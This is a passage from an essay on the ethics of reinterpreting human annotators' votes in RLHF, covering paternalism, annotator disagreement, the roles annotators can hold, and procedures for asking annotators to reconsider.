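### How far does the reply to paternalism reach?

Horter and colleagues raise an ethical objection to their own method, that developers risk paternalism when they let a language model decide what people truly prefer in spite of what they said. They reply that they reinterpret votes only in situations where long-running psychological experiments show that people choose less rationally. They add that a model that inherits human biases will pass them on to users, who may accept its answers with little questioning.

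The reply works well for the smaller dataset, BRU, because its questions have an answer key that doesn't depend on anyone's values. They cover errors such as the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes a fair coin more likely to land tails next.

It works less well for other sources of distorted feedback that Horter and colleagues name, including people's greater sensitivity to losses and their preference for immediate rewards. Psychologists have documented both thoroughly, but the mug experiment, which is part of the evidence on losses, doesn't show which price is mistaken. Bernheim and Rangel make the same point about impatience. If someone plans to choose one thing and then takes another, some people will trust the plan because it was made calmly, while others will trust the later choice because only then could the person fully appreciate the reward. An experiment can therefore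 show that something irrelevant influenced people without showing which of their choices to discard.

Experiments also show what people tend to do, whereas a bias detector has to assess individual votes. A confident tone may sway many annotators without having swayed a particular one, so the detector may fall back on what most people would want. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked Americans and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to choose between pairs of life stories. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, and the researchers estimate that it identified the majority preference in 86 to 92% of pairs. They also say that they can't establish the preferences of specific individuals. A detector with similar abilities could mistake an unusual taste for an error.

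The concern about users is a separate argument that doesn't depend on annotators' hidden preferences. A developer can refuse to train a chatbot to commit the gambler's fallacy because doing so would harm users, without claiming that the annotators secretly agreed, but it then has to defend the decision as its own.

### When disagreement is information

Annotators who vote against the majority may be careless, or they may see something that others miss. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works on disagreement in language data. Older methods assume that each item has one true label and treat disagreement as a sign of unreliable annotators. Huang and colleagues used one of these methods, from the 1970s, to estimate annotators' error rates. Newer "perspectivist" methods predict each annotator's answer or the distribution of answers across a population.

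Xu and Jurgens trace disagreement to the text, the task and the annotators. A sentence may be ambiguous, the instructions may be unclear, or annotators may have different experience, as when members of a community label gang-related language differently from academics. But some variation is random. One study in their survey found that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four tasks. Xu and Jurgens therefore distinguish random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn.

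That distinction helps a developer avoid treating every dissenter as noise, but the developer can't use it to tell a perspective from a bias, since both are systematic. Describing a disagreement also doesn't settle whose view should count. Xu and Jurgens found that researchers who assess fairness in this field mostly describe differences between groups without saying what would be fair.

Even a filter that seems neutral can favour one view. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Consistent annotators may be more careful or simply stricter, and consistency alone isn't enough to tell which. It is still unknown whether such filtering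 improves reward models.

### Who may overrule an annotator?

The answer depends on why the developer asked. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators can have:

- **Extension.** Annotators apply the developer's own judgement to more cases than the developer has time for. OpenAI's researchers described an early system, InstructGPT, as "aligning to our preferences", and favoured applicants who agreed with them. The developer may overrule any vote in this role.
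- **Evidence.** Annotators help to establish a fact, or what a community thinks. Better evidence can overrule a vote about a fact. If the question is what the community thinks, however, an expert's disagreement is no reason to change anyone's vote.
- **Authority.** Annotators decide on behalf of the public, like a small legislature. The developer can't overrule them merely for giving the wrong answer. Coyne argues that they have this standing only as a representative group, and only if the developer has agreed to be bound by them.

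Coyne warns against saying that annotators have one role while giving them another, because this can make the developer appear less responsible for a model's behaviour than it is. A developer would be doing this if it changed votes to fit its own idea of a good answer and then announced that it had recovered the public's true preferences. Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate questions and choosing the annotators' role for each. For example, experts could judge whether a reply to the unemployed user is accurate, while a representative panel decides how warm it should be.

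In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) describe RLHF as a mixture of survey research and content moderation. (Booth is also one of Horter's co-authors.) Like a survey, RLHF collects and combines people's judgements, but developers tell the raters in advance what "good" means and then filter out or merge their disagreements. They find that RLHF falls short of survey standards on whether the questions measure what they are meant to, which population the raters represent, and how developers combine and interpret the answers. Like content moderation, it determines what a system may say, but its rules are hard for outsiders to examine. They conclude that developers disclose too little for others to assess whose values a model reflects. A bias detector would add a rule about whose answers count, which developers would also need to disclose.

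### Asking the annotator again

One safeguard is to show annotators the suspected error and let them reconsider. Bleichrodt and colleagues similarly recommended interviewing patients face to face about their inconsistent answers. Infante and colleagues note that this assumes the patient already has consistent preferences or can be guided to form them. If an interview guides people towards consistency, they may form a new preference during it instead of revealing one they already had.

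Bernheim and Rangel explain that a choice between two earlier choices is just one more choice, so it deserves more weight only if there is independent reason to distrust the original. Suppose an annotator changes their vote after learning that a drug they thought was safe in pregnancy is dangerous. The new vote rests on a better understanding of the options. But if they change it after hearing that a response's warmth may have swayed them, it is unclear which vote to believe.

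People might accept a false suggestion that they had made a mistake. Wu's annotators missed most of the swaps and justified answers they had rejected, and Recchia and colleagues' participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those were wrong. A developer could measure this by asking some annotators again without any explanation. If 25% of them changed their votes, compared with 40% of those who saw the suspected error, the explanation would account for only 15 percentage points. The developer should also challenge some votes that are known to be correct. If annotators changed those votes just as often, the procedure would be measuring compliance. Nobody appears to have run such a trial on votes about AI outputs.

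Simpler checks can show whether there is a preference to correct. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating or rewording a small subset of items, and interviewing annotators about how they understand words such as "helpful". They also cite survey research in which answers changed greatly once people could say "I don't know", an option that many comparison tasks lack.

For votes that remain in dispute, Bernheim and Rangel recommend checking whether leaving them out changes the conclusion. In the example with 100 annotators, the brief reply wins only if the developer discards more than 57% of the votes for the warm one. Publishing that figure would let others judge whether that many of those votes could be mistakes.
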